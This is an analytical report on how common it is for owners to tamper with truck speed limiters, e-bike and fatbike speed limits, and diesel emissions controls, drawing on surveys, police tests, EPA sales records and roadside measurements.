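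American surveys produced figures close to the Australian ones, but the American figures count people instead of trucks. According to a 2008 review from the National Academies, between 22 and 27% of respondents reported tampering. The review's own questionnaire had a response rate of only about 7%. Delhaye and colleagues point out that the respondents were largely safety managers. A manager who has caught one driver in a fleet of 500 trucks can truthfully report tampering. The American limiters were also voluntary.

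The method of checking matters at least as much. An ordinary Dutch roadside inspection covers only the limiter's plate and seals. In an inspection aimed at limiters, officials also examine the engine software and the driving recorder, and measure the wheels' circumference by rolling the truck forward for five wheel turns. They send suspicious trucks to a workshop for a test on rollers. The tuning companies that Delhaye and colleagues interviewed said that altered software is hard to recognise without advanced equipment, so inspectors who check only plates and seals will miss much of it. The Polish figures also overstate tampering in one respect, since they include broken limiters and missing seals.

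British officials avoid these problems by measuring speed, and their recording sites exclude hills, which removes most of the doubt about coasting. But the legal limit for trucks on motorways is 60 mph, while the limiter is set to 56, so an altered truck doing 59 counts as compliant. This difference of about 6 km/h is large enough to matter. In Ontario, only 71 of the 239 trucks with a lawful setting were going more than 6 km/h above it.

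Even so, the British figures are good evidence that limiters remain effective on motorways. In 2024, 44% of cars and 47% of vans broke the motorway speed limit, compared with 2% of articulated trucks. On single carriageways, where the legal limit for these trucks is below 56 mph and the limiter doesn't prevent speeding, 36% of them broke it. This suggests that many drivers of these trucks speed when the limiter allows it and they can save time. Widespread tampering would raise the motorway figure, unless owners were content with an extra 3 or 4 mph.

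### Who could change the setting

North American and European owners had different access to the limiter. In North America the owner held the password, so the Engine Manufacturers Association argued in 2007 that any legal duty should fall on the owner alone. The engine makers and the truck makers' association, for which Clarke wrote, both called a fully tamper-proof limiter "highly unlikely".

Their reasons were partly technical. An engine maker does not know which truck an engine will go into, or what tyres and axle it will have, so it cannot finish programming the limiter at the factory. If makers controlled later changes, Clarke expected them to be overwhelmed by requests they could not verify. The associations also gave the commercial reason that customers had not asked for more security. The engine makers mentioned that many other engine settings were accessible only to manufacturers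 and authorised dealers. They had left the speed setting open because they sold it as a feature for owners.

Under American greenhouse gas rules issued in 2011, a truck maker could earn credit for a speed limiter, but only if it fixed the speed below 65 mph at the factory and made sure that nobody could disable the device. An expert whom Delhaye and colleagues consulted thought that few makers had done this, because they could meet the standard in other ways and fleet owners wanted to be able to switch the limiter off.

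In the European Union, truck owners cannot normally adjust the limiter themselves. An owner who wants it changed has to find a tuning company, pay a few hundred euros or more, and trust the company to keep quiet. In Ontario, an owner with the password and the software could change the limiter in the yard. This is a plausible reason to expect more tampering in Ontario, but the uncertainty about the 239 trucks makes it impossible to say how much more there was.

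Evidence from European coaches is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. Coach owners had no more access than truck owners did, yet Dutch inspectors found altered limiters on 3.2% of coaches and 0.9% of trucks. In Britain, between 10 and 20% of buses and coaches exceeded 70 mph on motorways, although limiters for these vehicles are set to about 62 mph. Some may have been too old or too light for the rule to cover. Delhaye and colleagues found no explanation in the literature. Coach operators may gain more from speed than hauliers do, because passengers notice when they arrive late.

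Even when only the manufacturer can change a limiter's settings, flawed software can let a driver disable it. An undated MLIT recall notice describes a vehicle whose speed-control program allowed drivers to switch off the limiter by tampering with one of its inputs. The maker replaced the engine control unit in every affected vehicle. Such a recall fixes the flaw for all owners at once, which roadside inspectors cannot do.

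### Whether cheating moved to driving hours

The Dutch inspections of 2014 turned up plenty of cheating, but hardly any of it involved speed limiters. Among the 11,375 heavy vehicles, 18% had falsified driving-time records. That is roughly 2,050 vehicles, against about a dozen with altered limiters. The records come from the tachograph, which logs driving time as well as speed so that officials can enforce the legal limits on drivers' hours. (The EU has since redesigned it.)

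A haulier would rather cheat on hours than on speed. The normal daily driving limit in the EU is nine hours. A driver who spends all nine on a motorway at 100 km/h instead of 90 covers an extra 90 km, the same distance that one more hour at 90 km/h would add. The longer day uses no more diesel per kilometre, and the truck looks like any other on the road. The faster truck burns more fuel and is easier to spot because it overtakes other trucks. In the terms of the tampering inequality, falsifying hours therefore offers a larger B and a smaller p.

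The Dutch figures do not show that limiters drove people to falsify their hours, because they show no growth in hours fraud as limiter fraud became harder. Limiter fraud was already a small share of the total in 2006 and 2007, when officials checked 1,310 trucks on three inspection days and recorded 309 frauds of all kinds, 12 of which concerned the limiter.

Tachograph fraud is also easier to find than limiter fraud, because an inspector can compare the tachograph's record with fuel receipts or toll data, while an altered limiter may leave no trace. Because the tachograph logs speed, anyone who has altered a limiter and uses the extra speed has a reason to falsify the tachograph as well. Some of the 18% may have been hiding speed along with hours.

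The United States has never required speed limiters on trucks, so truckers there cannot have switched between tampering with limiters and falsifying their hours, yet some still falsify their hours. In November 2026 the federal trucking regulator removed 133 electronic logging devices, the American counterpart of the tachograph, from its register. This was the most it had ever removed at once, according to Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. A few weeks later the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance published a study of carriers caught tampering with these devices. These carriers had higher crash rates, and inspectors ordered more of their trucks or drivers off the road, as Lockridge (2026) reports in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*. The study does not show that tampering causes crashes, since a firm that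 falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes.

Most likely, hauliers cheat when it is profitable, and driving a few kilometres an hour faster seldom earns them enough. If so, a low rate of tampering with speed limiters partly reflects how little most truck owners wanted to remove them.

Some hauliers may have avoided the limiter legally by buying vans. The campaign group Transport & Environment told the consultancy Transport & Mobility Leuven that Europe's van fleet grew by 60% between 1995 and 2010, while the fleet of light trucks grew by 25%. Vans were also exempt from the tachograph, the rules on rest times and the special driving licence, so the consultancy could not determine how much of the shift was due to the limiter.

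## Surveys and sales figures on faster e-bikes

Most truck owners had little to gain from a few extra kilometres an hour. An e-bike rider usually owns the bike, gets home sooner on a faster one, and has no employer holding the password. The removal inequality therefore implies that tampering should be more common on e-bikes than on trucks. It very probably is, but most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, kit sellers and police checks of one notorious type of bike.

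### The 25 km/h rule and how riders get round it

EU law treats an e-bike as a bicycle if its motor has a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts and helps only while the rider pedals, with the help tapering off and ending before the bike reaches 25 km/h. CONEBI's *Position Paper on Tampering of EPACs* (2025), from the European bicycle makers' confederation, adds that the motor may push the bike at up to 6 km/h without the rider pedalling, to help the rider set off. Riders of such bikes need no driving licence, number plate or motor insurance, and they may use cycle paths. A bike whose motor exceeds these limits is legally a motor vehicle.

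The rule requires the motor to stop assisting at 25 km/h, but a strong rider may legally pedal an e-bike at 35 km/h. A speed gun reading is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation than it is for a truck on a level road. An officer has to find out whether the motor still assists above 25 km/h.

*When the E-bike Takes Over* (Schrapel, Graf and colleagues, 2024) describes how an e-bike typically measures its speed. A magnet on a spoke passes a sensor on the frame once per turn of the wheel, and a computer divides the wheel's circumference by the time since the last pass. With a circumference of 2.2 metres, 25 km/h means one pass about every 0.32 seconds. As with a truck's limiter, the computer calculates the wrong speed if its input is false.

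Tuning kits either supply such an input or override the limit in the motor's software. *Illegal tuning of pedelecs and e-bikes* (Frieß, 2021) describes them as small electronic boxes, sold openly online, that take hardly any skill to fit. (A pedelec is an e-bike that helps only while the rider pedals.) *The Need for Speed* (Kaether, 2024) reports that many kits sit out of sight by the motor and that riders can switch some of them on and off with an app or a combination of buttons. Some riders instead add a throttle, which runs the motor without pedalling and so defeats a second mandated limit.

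### One Czech rider in ten

Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues (2026), in *Users of modified pedelecs*, completed 1,006 interviews with Czech e-bike riders, online and in the field. About 10% of the riders had a modified bike. Those riders were younger and more often male than the others, and they rode further in a year. They also had a worse record on helmets, alcohol and crashes, although people who ride a lot and drink would probably crash more on any bike.

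With a random sample of that size, sampling error alone would leave the true figure between about 8 and 12%. The bigger uncertainty is over who answered and how honestly. Some owners will have denied an offence. If one in three offenders did, the true rate would be 15%. But the choice of riders may have raised the figure, because interviewers in the field are more likely to meet people who ride often. If owners of modified bikes ride twice as far as others, and the chance of an interview rises in proportion, a true rate of about 5% would show up as 10%.

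Both adjustments rest on invented numbers, but they suggest how far off the survey could be. Denial is the better-known problem with questions about offences, so 10% is more likely too low than too high. Some owners would also have given misleading answers in good faith. A person who buys a tuned bike second-hand may not know it was modified, and somebody whose bike never had a limit can truthfully answer that nobody modified it.

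The survey is far better evidence than Czech officials had before. In August 2020 a road safety official at the transport ministry said that no official statistics existed, but that if sellers' claims were true, 150,000 to 200,000 Czech e-bikes had been tuned, usually to reach about 50 km/h. CDV's *Počet elektrokol roste, řada z nich má tuning* (2020), a press release from the research centre that later ran the survey, reported that the country probably had more than 250,000 e-bikes. The sellers' claims implied that well over half of these had been tuned. If 60% were tuned, about five in six of their owners would have had to deny it to produce a survey result of 10%. Tuning may have become rarer in the meantime, but it seems more likely that the sellers exaggerated, since they gain when tuning looks normal.

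### Where the German kit figure comes from

Germany's most quoted figure also comes from sellers. Ernst Brust, who founded a testing institute and serves as a sworn expert on e-bikes, told Kaether that Germans bought 265,000 tuning kits in 2022, five times as many as in 2018. *Safeguarding the European E-Bike Market* (2026), a white paper from the trade association European Cycling Industries, cites an estimate of 725,000 kits for 2018 to 2022. That total equals the sum of Brust's five annual figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

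Brust produced the figures for the trade magazine *SAZ Bike* by talking to individual shops that sold kits and extrapolating. Kaether doesn't say how many shops Brust talked to or how Brust extrapolated. The table combines Brust's figures with the number of e-bikes in use, taken from *2022 Market Data* (2023) by ZIV, the German bicycle industry association.

| Year | Kits sold | New e-bikes sold | Kits per 100 new e-bikes | E-bikes in use at year's end | Kits per 100 e-bikes in use |
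|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50,000 | 1.0 million | 5 | 4.5 million | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 70,000 | 1.4 million | 5 | 5.4 million | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 200,000 | 2.0 million | 10 | 7.1 million | 2.8 |
| 2021 | 140,000 | 2.0 million | 7 | 8.5 million | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 265,000 | 2.2 million | 12 | 9.8 million | 2.7 |

Brust's 12% for 2022 compares kits with new bikes rather than with all e-bikes in use, which makes tuning look more common than it was. The often-quoted figure of 11 million e-bikes in use is for the end of 2023, so it doesn't apply to 2022. The last column is not a tampering rate either, because kits from earlier years may still be in use. If every kit from the five years was still working on a German bike at the end of 2022, 7.4% of e-bikes had one.

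The true share could be lower, because some buyers lived abroad, never fitted the kit, or moved it from an old bike to a new one. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out sales by foreign web shops and software changes that need no kit. Velomotion (2023) reported that experts put the share of tuned e-bikes in Germany at 5 to 10%. The German Road Safety Council's *Verbot des Vertriebs von Tuning-Sets für Pedelecs* (DVR, 2024) stated that no exact figures existed and that industry experts assumed several per cent. The experts cited in both sources may well have drawn on Brust's figures, so their agreement adds little evidence.

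Brust's numbers suggest that kits sell in the tens or hundreds of thousands a year, but they aren't reliable enough to establish a fivefold rise. Sales nearly tripled in one year and then fell by 30%, which could reflect real demand during the pandemic or just a different handful of shops responding.

### Police tests of fatbikes

Police can test an e-bike's motor directly by putting the driven wheel on a roller, so the result doesn't depend on the honesty of riders or sellers. In 2024, Amsterdam police tested 215 fatbikes, thick-tyred e-bikes popular with Dutch teenagers, in 11 checks over five months. They found 117 altered bikes, or 54%, according to DutchNews.nl's *More than half of fatbikes in Amsterdam souped up, police find* (2024). Most had a throttle, and some had a manipulated computer. Riders paid fines of €290, and police confiscated 20 bikes.

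The 54% figure can't be generalised to all e-bikes, because the police tested only one type of bike in one city. DutchNews.nl does not report how they chose which fatbikes to stop, and they may have been more likely to stop riders who sped past without pedalling. The police also cannot tell from a roller test whether the rider, a shop or the factory fitted a throttle, so the 117 probably include some bikes that were never legal.

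National figures are less reliable. DutchNews.nl's *Police confiscated 10,500 illegal fatbikes last year* (2025) gives a total for 2024, but the Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament in April 2026 that no figures were available for seizures in 2024 and 2025, according to 1848.nl. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026) explains that fatbikes are not a separate category in police records. The 10,500 may be an estimate or may include other vehicles, so it is best left out of any calculation.

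road.cc reports that police had by then rolled out 247 new roller benches, and that officers can also ride a suspicious bike while a colleague uses a laser to measure the speed at which the assistance stops. Tweede Kamer (2026) records a member of parliament asking whether police were making full use of the rollers, given a fall in the number of fines. The fall could mean less tampering or less testing, and we can't tell which without knowing how many bikes were tested.

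According to a note from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, Dutch police imposed 1,642 fines between January and May 2026 for using or parking a vehicle without the required approval, a rate of roughly 3,900 a year. If all of them went to owners of illegal fatbikes, each fine was €290, and the country had 250,000 such bikes, an owner's expected fine would be less than €5 a year. With only 50,000 illegal fatbikes, it would be about €23. The larger risk for the owner is an accident, because liability insurance usually does not cover a tuned bike, but a fifteen-year-old is unlikely to give this risk much weight.

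British and German records contain fewer tests. According to European Cycling Industries, British police forces confiscated 937 illegal e-bikes in the year to August 2024, 83% more than the year before. The increase may reflect more police effort, more illegal bikes or both. Police in Nottinghamshire began using a portable roller at roadside stops in January 2026, and Hamburg has tried one too. Brust thought the chance of being caught in Germany was low, because officers would need special training and could not realistically unscrew the motor cover of every bike they stopped.

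### The older problem with mopeds

Riders were tuning mopeds long before e-bikes existed. A moped's limit is simpler to check than an e-bike's, because it applies to the vehicle's top speed, which a roller can measure directly. Unlike an e-bike, a moped also needs registration, insurance and type approval, meaning an authority has to approve the model before anyone sells it.

They have not ended the tampering. DVR's *Kleinkrafträder* (2024) asked the German government to change the approval rules to make mopeds harder to tamper with, and called on manufacturers to take effective measures voluntarily. Complaints about tuned mopeds are much easier to find than counts of them, so it is unclear whether their tampering rate is higher or lower than the Czech 10%.

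### Bikes that never had the limit

A rider who wants more speed can also buy a machine that already exceeds the limit. The legal version is the speed pedelec, which assists up to 45 km/h and requires a plate, insurance, a helmet and a moped licence. Few people want one on those terms. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV reports in *Pedelecs and speed pedelecs* (2022) that 26,000 speed pedelecs were registered in October 2020, against about 3 million ordinary pedelecs. The illegal version is a moped or light motorcycle that a shop or website sells as an e-bike, which gives the buyer the speed without the paperwork.

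European Cycling Industries collected evidence on non-compliant e-bikes from several countries. A French trade report from 2026 found that 8% of vehicles sold as e-bikes in France were legally motor vehicles. Italy's industry association estimated that Italians buy 20,000 to 25,000 non-compliant machines a year. Dutch inspectors seized more than 16,500 at the port of Rotterdam between July and September 2024. That is about 140 times the number of altered fatbikes that Amsterdam police found in five months of roller tests.

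Some of the largest figures in this debate do not show how many e-bikes exceed the legal limits. French authorities uncovered a fraud network that had handled over 70,000 e-bikes, but that was a customs case, and an e-bike imported without paying duty can still cut out at 25 km/h. In an official British survey, three in ten e-bike owners said they had converted an ordinary bicycle with a kit, which is lawful if the result stays within the limits.

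The data do not establish whether e-bikes sold over the limit outnumber legal ones that somebody has altered. The French 8% is a share of sales and the Czech 10% is a share of riders, and they are close enough that either group could be larger. Among Dutch fatbikes, those sold over the limit may well be the larger group. Industry insiders told DutchNews.nl (2025) that the country might have half a million fatbikes, with up to half of them, or 250,000, coming from unofficial channels. However, an unofficial seller can supply a legal bike, and the insiders compete with those sellers.

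Import records cannot settle the matter either, because until 2026 Dutch customs had no specific task concerning illegal fatbikes and did not count them. One inspectorate was responsible for mopeds and another for e-bikes, and often neither dealt with fatbikes. Goudzwaard (2026) complained in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Goudzwaard*, that inspectors checked almost only regular shops, while most illegal fatbikes arrived through online platforms, private sales and foreign web shops. As late as 4 December 2026, Van Leijen and Grinwis (2026) asked the minister in *Het bericht 'Verkeerszaken met fatbikes bijna verdubbeld, vaak met opgevoerd exemplaar'* whether the government had its own figures on the share of tuned fatbikes. They cited a legal insurer whose fatbike cases had risen from 344 to 672 in the first three quarters of the year, but the number of cases depends on the number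 of fatbikes and accidents as well as on tuning.

Bikes with a switchable limit fall between the two groups, because the user does the tampering but the manufacturer has made it a matter of changing a setting. Cyprus Mail's *Tampered electric bicycles clock triple the legal speed, police warn* (2026) reports that importers in Cyprus told police their bikes "leave the shop fully compliant at 25km/h" and that users then easily unlock them to reach up to three times that speed. CONEBI considers a bike a motor vehicle if it has any "off-road mode" that assists above 25 km/h, whether or not the owner uses that mode on the road. Dutch members of parliament Van Dijk and Stoffer wanted the same principle in national law. In *Motie van de leden Diederik van Dijk en Stoffer* (2026), they argued that an e-bike's construction should make assistance above that speed impossible, and that the unclear legal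 definition was hampering the police.

### Motors that detect tuning

The European e-bike standard, EN 15194, requires manufacturers to take effective measures against plausible kinds of manipulation. Bosch, which makes motors for many brands, describes its measure in *eBike Tuning*. The software uses a sensor to detect tuning during a ride, then shows an error code and reduces the motor's assistance. Riding for about 90 minutes in this state restores normal assistance, and the software resumes checking. After the third detection, only a dealer with Bosch's diagnostic tool can unlock the bike.

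This design improves on police roller tests because it checks the bike on every ride and applies the penalty without anyone having to stop the rider. The penalty is also well chosen, since a person who bought a kit to go faster ends up with a slow, heavy bicycle. Makers who never wanted a limit have no reason to install the design, so it does nothing about their machines.

No one knows whether detection reduces tampering. Bosch gives no figures on how often the software detects or misses a kit. After the industry's German members promised in 2016 to make tuning harder, kit sales in Brust's table rose, even relative to the number of e-bikes in use. The rise suggests that the effort failed, although some buyers may have been replacing a kit that a motor had detected. Comparing tampering rates between brands with and without detection would be more informative, and the Czech researchers' method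 could in principle supply those rates.

European Cycling Industries, which represents component makers among others, warns of "undetectable firmware hacks", which change the motor's own software and leave no trace for a roadside check to find. It concludes that police cannot enforce the rule effectively on the road.

Brust suggested a different check, in which every motor would have a standard socket from which an officer could read how much energy the bike had used over the last few kilometres. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so overcoming it for one kilometre at 40 km/h takes about two and a half times as much energy as at 25 km/h. On a legal bike, the motor would supply none of the energy at 40 km/h. But a steep hill or a headwind would also increase consumption, so the officer would need to know the bike's speed as well, and a kit that falsifies the speed could undermine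 this check too.

### Bans on selling kits

According to the motoring club ADAC, it is illegal in Germany to ride a tuned e-bike on public roads, but legal to sell the tuning kit if the seller warns buyers of this ban. That leaves the police to find the buyers. The German Road Safety Council considers the ban on use almost impossible to enforce and wants a ban on sales. One of its proposals would extend the existing ban on tampering with motor vehicles' speed limiters to e-bikes, and would cover anyone who makes or offers the software and devices for it. The industry association supports this proposal in ZIV (2025).

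In France, anyone who sells, fits or uses a kit to make an e-bike faster faces a fine of up to €30,000 and a year in prison. The law was in place by August 2020, when the Czech research centre warned holidaymakers about it. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 1774 has banned the sale of devices that modify an e-bike so that it no longer meets the state's legal definition.

There is almost no evidence on the effects of these bans. Brust praised the French law as effective action, and the German association cites it as a precedent, but neither offers a count of tuned bikes before and after. The French figure of 8% shows only that a large illegal trade in complete machines existed several years into the ban, and a ban on kits doesn't affect machines that are already fast when sold. A sales ban should at least drive kits out of ordinary shops and make them more expensive or riskier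 to buy. It will have less effect on foreign websites and on software changes that riders can copy.

Dutch law prohibits selling a tuning kit without approval, but a workshop that offers only the labour is not clearly committing an offence, according to the infrastructure minister's letter of April 2026. Companies that removed van and truck limiters benefited from the same gap a decade earlier. The minister commissioned a study of how common such services are for e-bikes and other two-wheelers, with the aim of banning them.

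By December 2026 the minister was studying a much broader measure, type approval and number plates for all e-bikes, according to Hart van Nederland's *Karremans onderzoekt kentekenplicht voor alle elektrische fietsen* (2026). At present an e-bike may go on the road unless it breaks the rules. Under type approval, an authority would have to approve each model before anyone could sell it. A milder option would require approval only for parts such as the drive, battery and brakes. Either option would give customs officers a simple reason to stop a container of unapproved bikes, but the persistence of moped tuning suggests that riders would still be able to unlock approved ones at home.

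## Sales records and exhaust tests on diesel emissions controls

Many owners would keep a truck's speed limiter without a law because it saves fuel. Emissions controls protect other people's lungs but save the owner nothing, and the owner pays for the parts, fluid and repairs. The removal inequality therefore implies more tampering with emissions controls than with speed limiters. Sales records, roadside measurements and inspections all suggest this is right, though few of them separate tampering cleanly from wear.

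### What the controls do and why owners remove them

Diesel engines give off soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine so that less NOx forms. A particulate filter traps soot. On cars and vans, a working filter removes 95 to 99% of it, according to the Dutch research institute TNO (2016). In selective catalytic reduction, a pump sprays a urea-based fluid, often sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust, and a catalyst then turns most of the remaining NOx into nitrogen and water. The engine's computer manages these devices and lights a warning lamp when one fails.

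Some owners remove diesel emissions controls to avoid maintaining them. Filters clog or break, and a new one costs about €2,000, according to The Brussels Times' *Removed particulate filters not detected during technical inspections*. A haulier also loses income while the truck is in the workshop. The exhaust fluid needs refilling, and many trucks automatically reduce engine power when it runs out, a feature the American government has proposed to remove. Other owners want more power, lower fuel consumption or a truck that looks and sounds tougher.

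### Counting defeat devices from sellers' books

The most detailed count is *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the federal ban on tampering and on making, selling or fitting defeat devices. The count draws on about five years of civil investigations. It covers only diesel pickups rated at 8,500 to 14,000 pounds fully loaded (3.9 to 6.4 tonnes), such as the Ford F-250, and includes only "full deletes", in which somebody removes or disables all the emissions hardware.

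A full delete almost always requires new engine software, because the original software would detect the missing parts. Sellers usually tie each copy of the new software to one truck at a time, so the investigators counted one altered truck per copy sold. They knew of 57 product lines and had sales figures for 45. For 18 of these, the figures came from the manufacturer. For the other 27, they had only distributors' records, so they estimated total sales by assuming that the records covered 25, 50 or 75% of them, depending on how many other shops offered the product.

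Recorded sales came to 352,109 and the scaled-up total to 557,478, so more than a third of the scaled-up total is extrapolation. About 3.79 million diesel pickups of this weight from model year 2003 or later were registered in the United States in 2016. That count excludes older trucks, which probably never had such controls. The scaled-up total equals 15% of the 3.79 million, and recorded sales alone equal 9%.

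Evan Belser, a senior EPA enforcement official, called the total "the floor" in The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. It leaves out the 12 product lines without sales figures, any seller the agency had not found, trucks with altered software but intact hardware, and every other kind of vehicle.

The figure is a good lower bound for the number of devices sold, but a less certain one for the tampering rate. Some buyers may never have installed the software, or may have moved it to another truck or refitted the controls later. Some altered trucks had been scrapped. The sales run to the end of 2019 but the registrations date from 2016, so the comparison misses the newest legal trucks. EPA said it was not estimating how common tampering was nationally. But the figure's omissions are probably larger than these corrections, so a true rate far below 9% seems unlikely.

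*Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*, a podcast by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, gives a much higher figure. Asked how widespread the problem was, the analyst Seth Gerhart answered, "No one really knows," then said the rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks, counting other types of truck, partial tampering and sellers the EPA had not identified. One member of the enforcement staff had supplied the number, and Gerhart described no calculation behind it. It deserves less weight than the 15% because it is an informed guess at an upper limit.

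The sales records also give some evidence of owners' motives. About half of the tampering happened when the truck was three years old or younger, and over 85% by the time it was eight. These ages are rough, because the investigators estimated them from the range of models each product fitted. Still, repair bills for worn-out parts are a poor explanation for removing controls from a two-year-old truck, and the wish for power, fuel economy or style is a better one.

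Owners also faced little risk of punishment. An individual who tampered could face a federal penalty of up to $4,819, but the EPA concentrated on makers, sellers and workshops. According to Gerhart, the agency cannot stop people from driving trucks that are already altered.

### What 15% does to the fleet's emissions

To estimate the extra pollution, the EPA multiplied the number of altered trucks by the miles each would still travel and by the increase in emissions per mile. In its roller tests, trucks without controls emitted about 8 to 10 grams of NOx per mile, while a modern truck with controls emits about 0.2. By this estimate, the altered trucks would release more than 570,000 tons of extra NOx over their remaining lives, equivalent to adding 9.72 million compliant pickups to the fleet.

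A fully compliant fleet would emit as much as 3.79 million compliant trucks. The actual one emits as much as 3.79 + 9.72 = 13.51 million, or about three and a half times as much. In general,

actual emissions ÷ compliant emissions = 1 + sk

where s is the tampering rate and k is the number of compliant trucks whose emissions would match the extra pollution from one altered truck. Here s is 0.147 and k is 17.4. With recorded sales alone, the fleet's emissions are about two and a half times the compliant level. At the same k, a tampering rate of only 1% would raise emissions by 17%.

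The value of k depends heavily on which controls the truck had when new, as these figures from the EPA study show.

| Controls fitted at the factory | Altered trucks | Equivalent extra compliant trucks | Extra trucks per altered truck (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation and a simple catalyst (2003–2006) | 72,904 | 21,016 | 0.3 |
| The same plus a particulate filter (2008–2010) | 129,555 | 184,871 | 1.4 |
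| The same plus a catalyst that stores NOx (2007–2012) | 150,954 | 2,623,886 | 17 |
| Recirculation, simple catalyst, filter and exhaust fluid (2010 onwards) | 204,066 | 6,889,968 | 34 |

Removing the controls from a 2015 pickup adds as much NOx as 34 legal trucks would, while removing them from a 2005 pickup adds little because that truck was already fairly dirty. As the standard becomes stricter, each act of tampering does more harm relative to a legal truck, even if tampering becomes no more common.

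Some evidence suggests that 17.4 is too high. According to The Day, the investigators based their emissions estimates on tests and modelling of three trucks with defeat devices. Gary Bishop, who measures exhaust at the roadside for the University of Denver, doubted the total because it implied that the average emissions of ageing pickups should have risen, and Bishop's local data showed no rise. The EPA also took its figures for unaltered trucks from laboratory tests or official certificates, but these trucks often emit more on the road. If unaltered trucks emitted three times as much as the agency assumed, and altered trucks no more than it assumed, tampering would raise the fleet's emissions to about 1.8 times the normal level instead of 3.6.

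### Whether inspection explains the differences between states

The EPA used more than 150,000 invoices from 18 enforcement cases to divide the national total among the states. The estimated share of altered pickups ranged from 2.7% in California to 25.6% in North Dakota, with 9.1% in New Jersey and 24.4% in Idaho.

Exhaust inspection alone does not explain the differences between states. Michigan, which does not test exhaust, had a rate of 21.0%. But neither North nor South Dakota tests exhaust, and South Dakota's rate was 12.1%, less than half of North Dakota's. Colorado has an inspection programme, yet its rate of 15.1% was slightly above the national figure. California differs from other states in more than inspection, because it has its own air regulator, which also pursues sellers. The invoices may also distort the ranking, because they show only where the customers of 18 sets of investigated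 firms lived.

Small checks of actual vehicles don't match the ranking well. *Efforts to Identify and Quantify the Prevalence and Emissions Impact* (Fulper, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports that EPA staff and contractors plugged diagnostic tools into trucks and inspected them for missing parts. At a Colorado auction site in July 2024, they tested all 67 vehicles and found three with possible tampering. In New Jersey that spring, they found ten among 51 heavy trucks. These trucks were mostly heavier than the pickups in the sales study. Colorado also forbids the sale of tampered vehicles, so an auction there is likely to have few.

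An older comparison from Utah favours inspection. In an EPA survey of August 1991, 15.2% of cars failed the carbon monoxide standard, compared with 5.6% of those from counties that had tested exhaust for several years, according to the local Deseret News. But only about 70 of the 502 cars came from those counties, so the 5.6% is about four cars. Researchers often judge inspection programmes by comparing vehicles from inside and outside the inspection area, but CRC (2020), a report for an American fuel and vehicle research body, warned that this method has significant shortcomings. People in the two areas may own different cars and maintain them differently. Inspection probably lowers tampering somewhat, but the state figures can't show by how much.

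### Tampering surveys before engine software

Tampering with emissions controls was common long before anyone could do it with software. The dates of the reports in EPA's series *Motor vehicle tampering survey* (1978) show that the agency surveyed cars repeatedly between 1978 and 1990. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) nevertheless described the pickup study as apparently the first attempt anywhere to quantify such tampering.

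Inspectors in these surveys checked each vehicle for missing or disabled parts, so the results didn't depend on what sellers or owners said. EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) covered 2,499 vehicles. Inspectors classed 18.0% as tampered and another 46.5% as "arguably tampered", meaning that they could not be sure. Only a third of the vehicles had all their controls present and apparently working. A later survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks of model years 1975 to 1984 in 14 cities found clear tampering in 22% and possible tampering in 29%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985).

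Counting only the clear cases gives 18% in the first survey and 22% in the second, while counting all possible cases gives 65% and 51%. The ranges are wide because inspectors could see that a part was damaged but often couldn't tell whether somebody had damaged it on purpose. Even the lower figures are above the 15% for modern pickups.

In the 14 cities, 14% of the vehicles had leaded petrol in an engine that required unleaded. Lead ruins the catalytic converter, so misfuelling was the easiest way to disable the emissions control. The driver only had to choose a different pump. According to *Environment Midwest*'s article *Tampering with auto emissions*, some motorists wrongly expected better performance, while others wanted to save money. Misfuelling ended without any need to catch drivers when American filling stations later stopped selling leaded petrol.

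Congressional auditors at the GAO concluded in *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) that active enforcement against tampering would take a large staff and was probably impractical at the federal level.

### Measuring exhaust as trucks drive past

A modern roadside instrument can measure a truck's exhaust as the truck drives past. It shines a beam of light across the lane, and gases in the exhaust absorb particular wavelengths. The instrument compares the NOx with the carbon dioxide, which shows how much fuel the engine burned, to calculate grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel. This is an outcome check, so false settings inside the truck cannot change the reading.

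In the summer of 2022, a Canadian air-quality group set up such instruments at six truck inspection stations in Alberta, a province with no law against tampering and no emissions inspection programme. *Real-world NOX emissions and health impacts from tampered and malfunctioning heavy-duty vehicles* (O'Hare, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,343 readings from Alberta's tractor trucks with 3,451 from Colorado, where tampering is illegal, and counts the trucks above a threshold for high emissions.

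Among trucks of model years 2010 to 2015, 49.3% exceeded the threshold in Alberta and 10.8% in Colorado. A truck with working emissions controls can briefly exceed the threshold, for example when its engine is cold, so O'Hare and colleagues subtracted Colorado's share and attributed the remaining 38.5% to tampering or malfunction. The same subtraction gave 21.2% for model years 2004 to 2009 and 4.7% for 2016 and later.

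The subtraction gives a conservative estimate because it treats every Colorado truck as unaltered and working properly, and it excludes altered Alberta trucks that would have had high readings anyway. Correcting for the second problem alone raises the estimate from 38.5% to about 43%. The readings from Alberta's 2010–2015 trucks also form two separate clusters across makes and engine types, one similar to newer trucks and one at about 19 times the legal limit. A difference in driving conditions would have raised the newer trucks' readings as well.

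But the light beam cannot distinguish a removed catalyst from a broken one, and a province without inspections will have more of both because nobody makes owners repair faults. So 38.5% is an estimate of the share of these trucks whose controls were missing or broken. An earlier study by the same organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation, put the share at 14%. Its researchers adapted the EPA's figures for pickups and assumed that heavy trucks would have a third as much tampering, partly because their operators would fear being caught across the border. The measurements suggest that this fear had less effect than the researchers expected.

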